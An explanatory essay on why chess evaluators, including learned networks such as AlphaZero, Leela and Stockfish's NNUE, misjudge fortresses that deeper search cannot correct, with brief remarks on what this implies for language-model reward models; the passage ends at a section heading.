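# Why learned evaluators miss static invariants, and what that implies for reward models

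## What an invariant is, and what an evaluator is asked to judge

An evaluator is a function that takes a state, such as a chess position or a piece of text, and returns a score. Chess programs use evaluators to choose moves, and developers of language models use them to decide which answers a model should learn to give. An invariant is a property of a state that stays true whatever legal moves or steps follow, or that one side can always restore after the other disturbs it. It is static if a reader can establish it from the present state, without playing out what follows. If an invariant determines the result, an evaluator that misses it can give a score that is far off, even in a program that plays better than any human.

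The best-known case is the chess fortress, a position in which the side with less material can hold off every attempt to win. In *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, Guid and Bratko (2012) observed that the leading programs of the time typically gave the attacker a winning score in fortresses but could not win them against adequate defence.

### Exact and approximate evaluators

Chess has no chance or hidden information, so every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with correct play. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes an exact evaluator as a function f(P) that equals +1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one. A machine with this function would need to look only one move ahead. It would compute f for the position after each legal move and play the move with the highest value.

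Some games have a simple function of this kind. In Nim, where two players take turns removing objects from heaps, a short calculation on the binary heap sizes determines who wins, and Shannon mentions a machine that used it to play perfectly. He expected that nobody would ever find such a function for chess. Working backwards from the end of every possible game would work in principle, but he estimated that there are 10¹²⁰ variations from the opening position. A machine checking one per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to check them all.

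Shannon's substitute was an approximate evaluator. For each side, it adds 9 points for each queen, 5 for each rook, 3 for each bishop or knight and 1 for each pawn, subtracts half a point for certain weak pawns, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. It then subtracts Black's total from White's. Shannon wrote that the principles behind this formula generalise from many games and have "only a kind of statistical validity", and he thought that particular counterexamples could probably be found to any of them. A fortress is a counterexample to the material count, the most heavily weighted term.

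Chess programs apply the evaluator at the end of lines of play, because a material count is meaningless in the middle of, say, a queen exchange. They choose moves by minimax search. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions, which are two plies away (a ply is one move by one player). In Shannon's example, Black's best replies hold White to +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first, and +1 becomes the backed-up value of the current position. The search can go to any depth, taking the minimum at Black's turns and the maximum at White's. Later programs added alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that provably cannot affect the choice, but every number in the tree still comes either from the rules, when a line reaches the end of the game, or from the evaluator.

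### Evaluators that learn

For decades programmers wrote the evaluator by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that uses a neural network instead. The network takes a position s and outputs a policy, which assigns a probability p to each legal move, and a value v. The value is a single number that estimates the final result z, where z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero uses one network for both outputs, though people often speak of a policy network and a value network.

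AlphaZero learns only from games against itself. At each turn it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which follows many lines of play from the current position and favours moves that the policy rates as likely, that have led to high values, and that the search has so far visited little. The share of visits each move receives gives a new and usually better set of move probabilities, π, from which the program picks its move. When the game ends, the rules supply z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

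l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value towards the result of the game, the second pulls the policy towards the search's probabilities, and the third keeps the parameters small. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a loop in which new games enter a queue of training data and older ones drop out, so the network keeps learning from slightly better play.

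The target of this training differs from Shannon's exact function, which gives a position's result under perfect play. A value function gives the expected final result from a state, which depends on how play continues. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes play in AlphaZero as continuing under the program's current policy. Squared error is smallest when v equals the average result. Suppose that the defender in a hypothetical fortress errs and loses 30 self-play games out of 100 and draws the other 70. The error is then smallest when v is +0.30 for the attacker, which matches the average result of those games even though the position's value under perfect play is 0.

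AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games in a match against Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional engines, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. A program that examines so few positions depends heavily on judging each one well. Conventional engines later adopted learned evaluation too. *PAWN* (2026), a paper on the values of chess pieces, traces the change to small, fast networks that first appeared in computer shogi in 2018 and now score positions in alpha-beta search. On the Elo scale of playing strength, it rates the original Stockfish at 2747 and Stockfish 18 at 3692, a gap at which the older program would be expected to win no games in a hundred.

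A reward model is a network that evaluates text. It reads a request and a language model's answer and returns a number, which a training procedure uses to make higher-scoring answers more likely. It usually learns from comparisons in which a judge has marked the better of two answers. Its target is somebody's preference, whereas AlphaZero learns from the game's result, z, which is determined by the rules of chess.

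### A fortress as a set of positions

The informal description of a fortress, that the attacker "cannot make progress", leaves open what would count as showing it. A formal definition uses a set. Call one player the attacker and the other the defender, and take positions in which the attacker is to move. A set F of such positions is a fortress if the defender has not lost in any of them and if, after every legal attacking move from every position in F, at least one of these holds:

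- the attacking move has itself ended the game without a loss for the defender;
- the defender has a reply that leads to a position in F;
- the defender has a reply that ends the game without a loss.

A defender who starts in F and chooses replies this way can never lose. Checkmate requires the attacker's move to leave the defender in check with no legal reply. Unless the game has already ended safely, the definition guarantees the defender a legal reply that returns to F, where the same guarantee applies.

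The theory of games on graphs treats positions as points and moves as arrows between them. *Alternating Traps in Muller and Parity Games* (2013) defines a trap for a player as a set of points where none of that player's arrows lead out and the opponent always has at least one arrow that stays inside. A fortress is a trap for the attacker if we include the positions in between, where the defender is to move.

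A four-piece ending illustrates the definition. White has a king, a light-squared bishop and a pawn on the h-file, at the edge of the board. Black has only a king, on h8, the square where the pawn would promote to a queen. Shannon's weights give White 3 + 1 = +4 for the bishop and pawn, before the small terms. That score would be fair with almost any other pawn, since a bishop and pawn normally win against a bare king, but h8 is a dark square, so the bishop can never attack it. According to ChessBase's *The wrong bishop*, this ending is a draw if the pawn is on the a- or h-file with a bishop that does not control the promotion square, and the defending king can reach that square in time. Both conditions hold here, so the true value is 0.

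To prove it, let F be the set of all legal positions in which White is to move, White has at most these three pieces, and Black's king is on g7, g8, h7 or h8.

Suppose first that Black's king is on g8, g7 or h7. After any White move, it can step to h8. The bishop cannot guard h8, which is a dark square, and a pawn on the h-file attacks only squares on the g-file. White's king could guard h8 only from g8, g7 or h7, but those squares all touch one another, so it would have to stand beside Black's king, which the rules forbid. If the pawn has just promoted on h8, nothing protects the new piece and Black's king captures it, leaving White with only a king and bishop, which cannot give checkmate.

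Now suppose Black's king is on h8. By the same reasoning, White cannot put it in check, and the pawn cannot advance onto an occupied square. If Black has a legal move, the king either goes to one of the neighbouring squares, which keeps the position in F, or captures the pawn, which draws the game. If Black has no legal move, the game is drawn by stalemate. ChessBase describes Black's king going back and forth between g8 and h8, with stalemate resulting when White tries to confine the king further by advancing the pawn to h7 or placing the bishop on e6.

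The proof uses invariants of two strengths. The bishop can never leave its colour, and the pawn can never leave its file because Black has no piece for it to capture. The black king's position near the corner does change, and Black has to keep restoring it.

This ending has long caused trouble for chess engines. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Wrong Color Bishop and Rook Pawn* lists it among the fortresses that programmers need to write into the evaluation function because search would not evaluate them properly. In *A|H pawn && wrong bishop v K*, a thread on a forum for engine programmers, Jenkins reported that his engine Lozza often steered into this ending with a score in its own favour.

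### Proving a win and proving that no win exists

The proof of a forced win is a finite tree of moves. The tree contains one move at each of the attacker's turns and every legal reply at each of the defender's turns, and every branch ends in checkmate. Anyone can check the proof by playing through the branches, and a deep enough search will find it.

A search that explores a fortress finds nothing of the kind. If a program looks 20 plies ahead and finds no checkmate, it has shown only that there is no forced checkmate within 20 plies, which is also true of a position where checkmate comes at ply 21. "White can never win" is a claim about continuations of every length. The set F proves it, together with a test of each member that looks only one attacking move and one reply ahead. In the ending above, F has at most about 50,000 positions (4 squares for Black's king, 64 for White's, 32 for the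 bishop and 6 for the pawn, plus the few without a bishop), and two short paragraphs of argument covered them all. An object like this, which a simple program can check and which then settles a claim about every continuation, is called a certificate.

*Games on Graphs* (2024) states the asymmetry in general terms. In a reachability game, a player tries to reach a target, and in a safety game, a player tries to stay within a set of safe positions for ever. A finite number of moves can show that play has reached the target or left the safe set, but not that it will always stay safe. In a fortress, checkmate is the attacker's target, and every draw counts as a success for the defender.

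Every position nevertheless has exactly one of the two kinds of proof. The attractor is the set of positions from which the attacker can force a win. To compute it, we start with the positions where the attacker has given checkmate. We then repeatedly add every position where the attacker is to move and can reach one already in the set, and every position where the defender is to move and cannot avoid one, until there are none left to add. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) states that the positions outside an attractor always form a trap, which it calls a closed set, and that computing the attractor takes time proportional to the number of arrows in the graph. So if the attacker has no forced win from a position, some F containing that position exists, whether or not anyone can describe it.

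For endings with very few pieces, programmers have computed the true value of every position and stored the values in endgame tablebases, so a tablebase can serve as an oracle. ChessBase describes an early version of the program Fritz that found the only drawing move in a wrong-bishop position in zero seconds by looking it up. Chess as a whole has too many positions for this, something like 10⁴³ by Shannon's estimate. In a middlegame fortress with many pieces left, F exists but may have no short description, and then it is less clear that the invariant is static in any useful sense.

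The fifty-move rule in chess blurs this contrast slightly. A player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so games between players who make such claims are finite, and a finite tree could in principle prove a fortress too. That tree would be impractically large, since ten legal attacking moves at each turn already give 10⁵⁰ lines over fifty turns. A program can shrink it enormously by detecting repeated positions, but if it collects those positions and checks that play cannot leave them, it has begun to build F.

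### Invariants and invariance

A chess fortress, the nim-sum of a Nim position, and the stability of a text's score under rewording are easy to confuse.

A fortress is a set of states that the game stays within, even though the pieces may move a good deal. It stays there only because one player keeps choosing the right replies.

The nim-sum is the sum of the heap sizes, added in binary without carrying. When it is zero, the player to move loses against correct play, because every move makes it nonzero and the opponent can always make it zero again. The zero positions therefore satisfy the same closure condition as F, with the player who has just moved as the defender. The nim-sum alone is enough to identify a zero position, while identifying a fortress usually requires several facts about where pieces stand and what they can attack.

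An evaluator is invariant if its score stays the same when the input changes form but keeps its meaning. In Go, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, and Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, exploited this by training on all eight versions of each position. For a reward model, the corresponding change is rewording the answer.

Detecting an invariant and having invariance are separate properties, and an evaluator can have either one without the other. The ending with Black's king on h8 has a mirror image on the other side of the board, with a pawn on the a-file and a dark-squared bishop, which is also drawn. An evaluator that scores both positions at +4 has invariance under this reflection but misses the invariant in both. One that scores the first at 0 and the second at +4 detects the invariant only in the first position and lacks invariance.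 A test that rewrites inputs and compares scores would flag the second evaluator and pass the first.

### Wrong scores and wrong moves

An evaluator that misses a fortress returns a wrong score, but the program may still choose the right move, because it chooses moves by comparing scores. If the scores of all available positions are off by the same four points, their ranking doesn't change. An engine playing Black in the corner ending might therefore score itself four points down at every turn and still shuffle between g8 and h8 until the game is drawn, so the error would not show in its results.

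The error matters when a program must choose whether to enter a fortress. ChessBase describes a test position from the 1980s in which White's king could capture either a bishop or a knight. Taking the knight drew, because it left Black with the wrong bishop for its pawn. Early programs usually chose the losing capture, partly because they valued a bishop more highly than a knight. The stronger side can make the same mistake. In a position that Guid and Bratko take from an endgame manual, White has a slow winning plan, but the programs of the day all captured Black's queen with a knight instead. Black recaptured with a pawn and could then close the position completely. White had a queen against a bishop but could no longer win.

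An engine can also evaluate a position correctly and still play it badly. Guid and Bratko tested a 2006 version of the engine Rybka on the elementary win with king and rook against king, without a tablebase. At search depths of four plies or more, it gave every winning position in this ending the same score, 4.92. The positions were indeed winning, but the engine could not use the score to prefer those closer to checkmate. With a ten-ply search, it failed to win 19 of 100 games that began sixteen moves from mate. In a separate set of games from random starting positions, it won every game with a search of only two plies, where the scores did vary.

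A network can also get both the move and the evaluation right. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a fortress in which the network CF-240M picks the only drawing move and scores the position as a draw. The paper includes it among examples that it says elude the top minimax-based engines. This one position, chosen for illustration, doesn't show how often the network succeeds, but it does show that learned evaluators don't always misjudge fortresses.

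## Why deeper search does not reveal a fortress

Many evaluation errors disappear when a program looks further ahead. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) gives an example from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements. The highest score for any arrangement was +5.89 pawns at a search depth of 10, but the leading scores clustered around +0.79 at depth 40. None of the top three arrangements at depth 10 was still in the top three at depth 20 or beyond.

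Deeper search can correct errors caused by the horizon effect, but it does not remove a mistaken winning score in a fortress, even though the two errors look similar.

### Losses just beyond the search

When a search stops at a fixed depth, anything that happens later affects the score only if the evaluator can detect it in the final position. A program about to lose a piece can therefore raise its score with moves that postpone the loss beyond that depth. The piece is still lost, and the postponing moves often worsen the position too. Berliner (1973) named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* and traced it to the way static evaluation interacts with the rules for ending a search.

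Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives an example that Friedel (2020) retells in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*. A black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black traps it by playing a pawn to c4. A three-ply search finds this loss, so it chooses 1.e5 instead, which attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so the search's main line is 1...dxe5 2.Bb3, which brings it to its three-ply limit. Black cannot capture the bishop immediately, so the score shows the loss of only a pawn.

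On the next turn the threat to the bishop is still there. The program now gives up a rook for a bishop, again so that Bb3 comes on the last ply. Berliner had watched programs continue this way for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

He also described a positive form of the effect, in which a program takes an advantage too early or counts one it cannot keep. In one of his examples, a five-ply search trades pawns and rooks so that a white knight reaches a strong central square on the last ply. Black then drives the knight away with a pawn.

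The main remedy is quiescence search, which continues past the nominal depth until the position is quiet, usually by following captures. Shannon had already warned that his evaluator applied only in "relatively quiescent positions", as *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) recalls. Quiescence search keeps a program from stopping in the middle of a queen exchange, but it doesn't save White in Berliner's example, because the pawn move that traps the bishop captures nothing.

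Programmers therefore also make programs search particular lines more deeply. A player whose queen is trapped can keep giving check until the search reaches its depth limit, so the capture never appears in the search. Hyatt (2006), in *What is horizon effect?*, explains that programs counter this by searching one ply deeper after each check. Another method, singular extensions, deepens the search where one move is clearly better than the alternatives. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Singular Extensions* traces this method to a game in which two programs followed a long forced line and neither could calculate who would come out ahead until they had played along it.

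All these methods assume that a longer search would reach some event that changes the score. This is true of the classic traps, and faster computers have largely eliminated them. Friedel wanted readers to experience the play of a 1983 program and imagined limiting a modern engine to a thousandth of a second per move, but even then it would easily win one of his test positions.

In one of Berliner's chess examples, White is a pawn ahead in a king-and-pawn ending and wins by walking the king round through a3. Adding a white pawn on b4 and a black pawn on b5 makes the ending a draw, even though White is still one pawn ahead. Berliner considered it much harder to judge whether such an ending is a win or a draw than to find the right plan in the winning version.

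### Why the score stays the same

A fortress F, as defined earlier, is a set of positions with the attacker to move. After any attacking move, either the game has ended without a loss for the defender, or the defender can end it without losing or return to F. Suppose an evaluator gives every position in F the same positive score m. If we ignore draws by repetition and the fifty-move rule for now, we can show that a minimax search returns m at every depth.

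Let Vₖ(s) be the backed-up value of position s, from the attacker's side, after a search of k moves by each player, or 2k plies. With no search it is the evaluator's own score, so V₀(s) = m for every s in F. At greater depths,

Vₖ₊₁(s) = max over attacking moves [ min over replies Vₖ(s′) ]

where s′ is the position after the move and the reply.

**The score cannot rise.** Suppose Vₖ is at most m everywhere in F, as it is when k = 0. Whatever the attacker plays from s, the defender either has a reply that leads back to F or gets a result worth 0 or less to the attacker. The defender chooses the reply with the lowest value, so no attacking move is worth more than m, and therefore Vₖ₊₁(s) ≤ m. By induction, the bound holds at every depth.

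**The score cannot fall if the attacker can wait.** The lower bound needs an extra condition, because the defender might otherwise be able to win back material. Assume that the attacker always has a waiting move after which every reply leads either to F or to a position worth at least m at every search depth, such as one where the defender has blundered. If Vₖ is m throughout F, that waiting move is worth at least m, so Vₖ₊₁(s) ≥ m. Combined with the upper bound, this means Vₖ₊₁(s) is exactly m.

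A search with an odd number of plies stops after a move by the attacker. The same argument works if the evaluator also scores the resulting positions at m.

In practice the scores vary a little as the pieces move. If they stay between a and b throughout F, then by the same steps the backed-up value does too, provided the waiting move never lets the value drop below a. A deeper search of a fortress therefore applies the same evaluator to more positions in F, and if the evaluator misses the invariant in all of them, the search has no correct score to pass back.

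The corner ending with the wrong bishop is a simple example of this. With Shannon's piece values, the bishop and pawn are worth +4 wherever they stand. As long as White can keep both and avoid stalemate, a search of 2, 20 or 60 plies still returns +4. Modern engines make the same kind of error in far more complex positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a drawn game in which Stockfish gave an evaluation of +7.

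### What the fifty-move rule would take

The fifty-move rule places a draw beyond the search horizon, so a search extended to 100 plies could in principle reach it and return the correct value of 0.

To prove the draw this way, a program needs only one good reply at each of the defender's turns, but it must consider every attacking move. If there are b of them each time, the tree has b⁵⁰ lines. Stockfish's release announcement for version 18 gives a speed of over 500 million positions per second on the highest-end hardware. Counting only one position for each line, the search would take roughly this long:

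| Attacking moves at each turn | Lines | Time at 500 million positions per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 26 days |
| 3 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 45 million years |
| 10 | 10⁵⁰ | 6 × 10³³ years |

Even these figures hold only if the attacker makes no captures or pawn moves, since each one resets the count to zero. In the corner ending, a pawn on h2 can advance five times before it reaches h7. White can make each advance just before the fifty moves are up, delaying the draw for up to about 300 moves by each player.

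Checking F directly takes much less work. The corner fortress has about 50,000 positions, and White has at most 25 legal moves in each (8 with the king, 13 with the bishop and 4 choices of promotion), so there are at most about 1.25 million attacking moves to answer. A program only has to visit each position once and confirm that every attacking move has a safe answer.

Real engines fall somewhere between these extremes. *Neural Networks for Chess* describes the table in which a program stores positions it has already searched, so that it can reuse their scores instead of searching them again when another line reaches them. But a position with 10 quiet plies behind it is much further from a fifty-move draw than the same position with 90. To prove the draw by the rule, a program must keep such cases apart, which can mean storing up to 100 versions of each position. That is manageable for the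 corner ending but not for a fortress with many pieces. Endgame tablebases avoid forward search by working backwards from finished games (retrograde analysis), but only with few pieces on the board.

Stockfish's programmers have also built the fifty-move count into the evaluator. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190915-2337* (2019) records a change by Stéphane Nicolet that lowered endgame scores as the count rose, and he listed fortresses among the cases where it helped. The new version won 5,080 games and lost 4,805 in the faster of two tests. Fortresses may account for little of the gain, because Nicolet noticed that the change also made Stockfish more likely to push a pawn or exchange a piece in the middlegame after several aimless moves.

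In a forum thread on the current version, syzygy and chrisw (2025), in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, discuss a line of code that changes a score v to

v × (1 − c/212)

where c is the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move. At c = 100 a little over half the score remains, so +7 would become about +3.7. An earlier version reduced the score all the way to zero, but automated tuning favoured the weaker reduction. As chrisw points out, once the count has reached 80 or 90, a few milliseconds of search are enough to reach the draw and return 0.0. By then the players have been in the fortress for at least forty moves, which is too late to help the program decide whether to enter it.

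In *endgame challenge*, two other programmers, bob and shiv, discuss what would work earlier. Bob says a program can either search deeply enough to find that nothing happens for fifty moves or recognise the fortress in its evaluation. A program that does neither "just stumbles into the position with no idea", and may draw a game it could have won or lose one it could have drawn.

### A flat score as a warning sign

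Search cannot correct the score, but Guid and Bratko built a method for detecting fortresses from the score's lack of change as the search deepens. They argued that in a position that is really won, a program's score should rise with depth, because a deeper search gets closer to winning more material or giving checkmate.

In *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, Guid (2010) tested how engine scores change with search depth on more than 40,000 positions from World Championship matches. The engines Crafty and Rybka searched each position to every depth from 2 to 12 plies. In positions where White was ahead by at least two pawns at 12 plies, the average score rose steadily with depth. In positions that Rybka scored within about half a pawn of equality at 12 plies, the average moved towards zero as depth increased.

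In a 1954 championship game, for example, Botvinnik pushed a pawn to a6 against Smyslov and won five moves later. Crafty's score for that push rose from 2.77 at 7 plies to 3.24 at 11 and 4.54 at 17.

The averages for won positions should be read with some caution because Guid sorted positions by their score at the deepest search, so some entered the winning group because that score happened to be high. This would make the scores from shallower searches look lower even if depth had no real effect. It would not explain why scores for near-equal positions shrank with depth.

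In a fortress, the score should stop rising as the search deepens. Guid and Bratko first looked at the blocked position that arises when White takes Black's queen in the endgame-manual example. Rybka's score stayed between −6.80 and −6.74 at every depth from 2 to 20 plies. White is far ahead, so the minus sign presumably means that Rybka scored the position from Black's side. The score varied by only 0.06 pawns over eighteen extra plies, as the induction predicts for an evaluator that gives nearly the same score throughout a fortress.

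Their second sign is that several moves get nearly the same score. If many attacking moves let the defender restore the fortress, they all lead back to positions with nearly equal evaluations. In a simple fortress where White cannot get past a barrier on the kingside, Rybka's five leading moves had practically identical scores from a search depth of 9 plies onwards.

Guid and Bratko then took twelve positions that the chess trainer Mark Dvoretsky had identified as fortresses in the same manual. Rybka and another leading engine, Houdini 1.5a, searched each of them to depths from 2 to 20 plies. In all twelve positions, both programs' scores levelled off at some depth, although Houdini's continued to oscillate slightly. Guid and Bratko therefore treat a high score as a sign of a fortress if it stops rising as the search deepens.

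### When a flat score misleads

By induction, constant evaluations in a fortress produce a flat score. The rule relies on the converse, that a flat score means a fortress. This can fail because won positions can produce flat scores too.

Guid and Bratko's own paper contains a case where a flat score did not indicate a fortress. The 2006 version of Rybka scored every won king-and-rook ending at 4.92 until checkmate came within range of its search. The attacker could always stay among positions worth 4.92, and the defender could not escape from them. The steps of the induction therefore apply, even though every position was a win. A flat score can mean that the evaluator doesn't distinguish between the positions that play can reach. Later versions of Rybka did not have this fault.

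The other counterexample is a blocked position, also from Dvoretsky, in which White seems unable to make progress. The scores of Rybka's leading moves barely changed up to 20 plies. White can still win by pushing a pawn from g3 to g4 and then sacrificing a second pawn to break through. Under its normal settings, Rybka did not recommend g3–g4 at any depth up to 30 plies. When it had to compute an exact score for every legal move, g3–g4 became its first choice at 17 plies.

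The settings matter because an alpha-beta search usually establishes only that other moves are no better than the current favourite, and engines tend to search unpromising moves less deeply. A pawn sacrifice looks unpromising until the search reaches the breakthrough. When the main score is flat, Guid and Bratko therefore recommend a second step of computing an exact score for every move and looking for a move whose score rises with depth, even if it is still lower than the others. The score of g3–g4 was already rising between 2 and 10 plies. Their computer analysed all the moves to 12 plies in under ten seconds, so the extra step was practical here. They did not measure how often a rising score leads to a real win.

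The rule's error rate also cannot be determined from twelve fortresses. Even if they had been a random sample, detecting all twelve would still be compatible with missing about one fortress in five. More importantly, Guid and Bratko chose positions already known to be fortresses, so the test could not show how often the rule wrongly flags a won position. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 positions with winning scores are fortresses, and that the rule flags all 10 along with 5 per cent of the genuine wins. It would then flag about 60 positions, only 10 of them fortresses. Guid and Bratko called for an evaluation on a statistically significant set of cases.

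Choosing a precise threshold is difficult as well. In *Endgame fortress handling*, Tsvetkov proposed that a program declare a draw if it leads by more than three pawns, its score has not improved by more than half a pawn in ten moves, and few pieces remain. He excluded middlegames because they contain too many pawn breaks that a search might overlook. He listed positions that he took to be fortresses and that his rule would count as draws. He later noticed that in one of them, with a queen against two knights, the queen could probably get through.

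In the same thread, the programmer H. G. Muller objected to using ten moves of search at all. He argued that most of the positions could be recognised as draws at 0 ply from features such as interlocked pawn chains, a trapped king, or an attacker with almost all its strength in one piece. These features could trigger a closer check of part of what makes a set of positions a fortress, such as whether a lone queen can ever attack something undefended.

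A small comparison posted there partly supports him. A user called Ferdy gave 45 engines one second on each of eight fortress positions and awarded up to 100 points for each, depending on how close the engine's score was to zero. Fire 4 earned 537 points out of 800, Stockfish 296 and Rybka 2.3.2a only 80. Eight positions are too few for a reliable ranking, and some engines search faster than others, but the wide spread at equal thinking time suggests that the results depend heavily on what the programmers put into each evaluator.

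More recent engines use search results to adjust the evaluator's scores. Chessify's *stockfish 18 available for online analysis* lists better fortress detection among that version's improvements, and Chess Analysis attributes it to a mechanism called correction history. Broadly, the engine records how far its searches have moved the evaluator's score in similar positions and uses that record to correct later scores. The induction shows that a search that stays inside F and reaches no draw barely changes the score, so the engine has almost nothing to record. The mechanism can help only when some lines reach a draw, for instance by repetition or stalemate.

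## What neural chess evaluators see in blocked positions

Deeper search barely changes a fortress's score, so a correct score has to come from the evaluator. Neural networks score some fortresses correctly and others about as badly as a material count does.

An engine that scores a position wrongly can lose the game. *Neural Networks for Chess* shows a blocked position from a 2008 online game between Rybka and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. Rybka was ahead in material and avoided a draw by repetition, although with that pawn structure, trying to force a win would lose. It eventually made a bad move, and Nakamura won.

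### The Penrose position

In 2017 the physicist Roger Penrose proposed a chess puzzle in which Black is far ahead in material but cannot win. White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. By Shannon's piece values, Black leads 33 points to 4.

Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are wedged together, so only the bishops can move. All three bishops are on dark squares, and White's pawns are all on light squares. White's king can also stay on light squares by moving between e2 and d1. Let F be the set of positions with Black to move in which White's king is on e2 or d1, the bishops are on any free dark squares, and everything else is unchanged. From any position in F, Black's only legal moves are bishop moves that capture nothing and give no check, and White can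 then return to F by moving the king to the other of its two squares. F has only 5,200 positions, which is 2 king squares times 2,600 arrangements of the bishops.

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested a web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, on four drawn positions in which Black's material varied. Stockfish scored the position as a draw when Black had one bishop, but not when Black had two. It scored the position as a draw again when they replaced the second bishop with three pawns, but not when they added a fourth pawn. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that engines misjudge such positions once the material advantage passes some threshold.

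Datta wrote in *CHESS#1244*, a newspaper column about the puzzle, that engines playing White find the drawing moves without error but evaluate their position as lost.

### Stockfish's small network and Leela's large one

In 2020, Stockfish 12 adopted a neural evaluator called an NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Its original inputs encoded which piece stands on which square. A move changes only a few inputs, so the engine can update the first layer's result instead of recomputing it. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) describes the NNUE as a shallow four-layer network built for speed on an ordinary processor.

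Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that reproduces AlphaZero's method, uses much larger networks and searches far fewer positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies a Leela network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and it treats the 64 squares much as a language model treats words. Leela normally receives several past positions as well as the current one, but a version fine-tuned to use only the current position performed equally well. Most of what this network uses is therefore available in the current position, as a static invariant would be.

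AlphaZero's original network was convolutional. Each layer of such a network combines a square with its immediate neighbours, so information needs about seven layers to cross the board. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets any square draw on any other within a single layer. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers compute how strongly square i attends to square j from

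eᵢⱼ = (xᵢW^Q + a^Q_ij)(xⱼW^K + a^K_ij)ᵀ / √d

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the network's current descriptions of the two squares, d is their length, and W^Q and W^K are learned matrices. The vectors a^Q_ij and a^K_ij are also learned and are specific to that pair of squares. The network can therefore learn that c1 and h6 are closely related for a bishop although they are far apart.

Many of the attention patterns in CF-240M, Monroe and Chalmers's largest network, each follow the moves of one type of piece. Another pattern links each square to others of the same colour, which they think may help the network judge where bishops can go. Square colour also decides the result in the wrong-bishop ending and the Penrose position.

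Monroe and Chalmers found that, in a small version of the network, replacing a simpler way of encoding position with the pairwise vectors raised the accuracy of predicted results from 89.11% to 89.53% and the accuracy of predicted moves from 57.44% to 59.27%. They did not repeat the comparison on fortresses specifically, so these figures don't test whether long-range attention helps a network recognise a blockade. That conjecture is reasonable, since a blockade holds only if every entry point is closed.

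### What the networks learn to predict

The training target limits how good a network can be. According to the Stockfish 12 announcement, its network was trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. If those evaluations came from an engine that scored fortresses as wins, the network would learn to do the same. A game's result at least records that the attacker failed to win, although it also depends on how well both sides played.

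Leela's networks learn from game results, and newer ones report them in more detail than AlphaZero did. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, describe an added output that gives separate probabilities W, D and L for a win, a draw and a loss. AlphaZero's single value v corresponds to

v = W − L

This subtraction discards the draw rate. A position that one side draws 80% of the time and loses 20% of the time has v = −0.2 and could be a fortress. A position that it wins 40% of the time and loses 60% of the time has the same value, even though it has no draws and looks nothing like a fortress.

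In the hypothetical fortress where the defender loses 30 of 100 self-play games and draws the rest, AlphaZero's target is +0.30 for the attacker, which could also describe an ordinary small advantage. With three outputs, the target is 30% win, 70% draw and 0% loss, so the network has to represent that most games were drawn, although the 30% still comes from the defender's mistakes. It is an open question whether the extra outputs help a network recognise fortresses or only make its evaluation easier to read.

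In 2020 the developers added another output, which predicts how much longer the game will last. According to Lc0 (2020), it should help the search take shorter routes to a win and reduce aimless shuffling. This addresses the opposite problem, a won position where every score is the same.

### The fortress in Monroe and Chalmers

Monroe and Chalmers present a fortress from a rapid game between Leela and Stockfish in the 23rd Computer Chess Championship. Leela, using a 190-million-parameter transformer that Monroe and Chalmers had trained, built the fortress from a lost position and drew. When they later gave CF-240M a position from the game, it assigned 92.8% of its move probability to Kg7, the only drawing move, and estimated a 2.2% chance of winning, 76.3% of drawing and 21.5% of losing.

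Stockfish scored the same position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers equate +3 with a winning probability of roughly 99% or more. One evaluation by a large network was much closer to the truth than an enormous search with a small network, but the large network still gave the defender more than a one-in-five chance of losing.

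In a second example, from another game against Stockfish, Leela was Black and trapped a white rook on b3 by pushing a pawn to b4. CF-240M preferred this move, with a probability of 37%, and estimated a 40.3% chance of winning. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn on b2, the trap no longer worked. The estimated chance of winning fell to 17.1% and the probability of b4 to 4.76%, even though removing the pawn improved Black's material balance. This edit should change the score, unlike the reflections and rotations in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), which should leave it unchanged.

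Monroe and Chalmers selected these two positions in 2024 to illustrate their network's style, both from games in which their networks had outplayed Stockfish. They are not a benchmark, because a fair estimate would need fortresses chosen without knowing how the network scored them, together with similar positions that are actually winning.

### Diverse players and practice on fortresses

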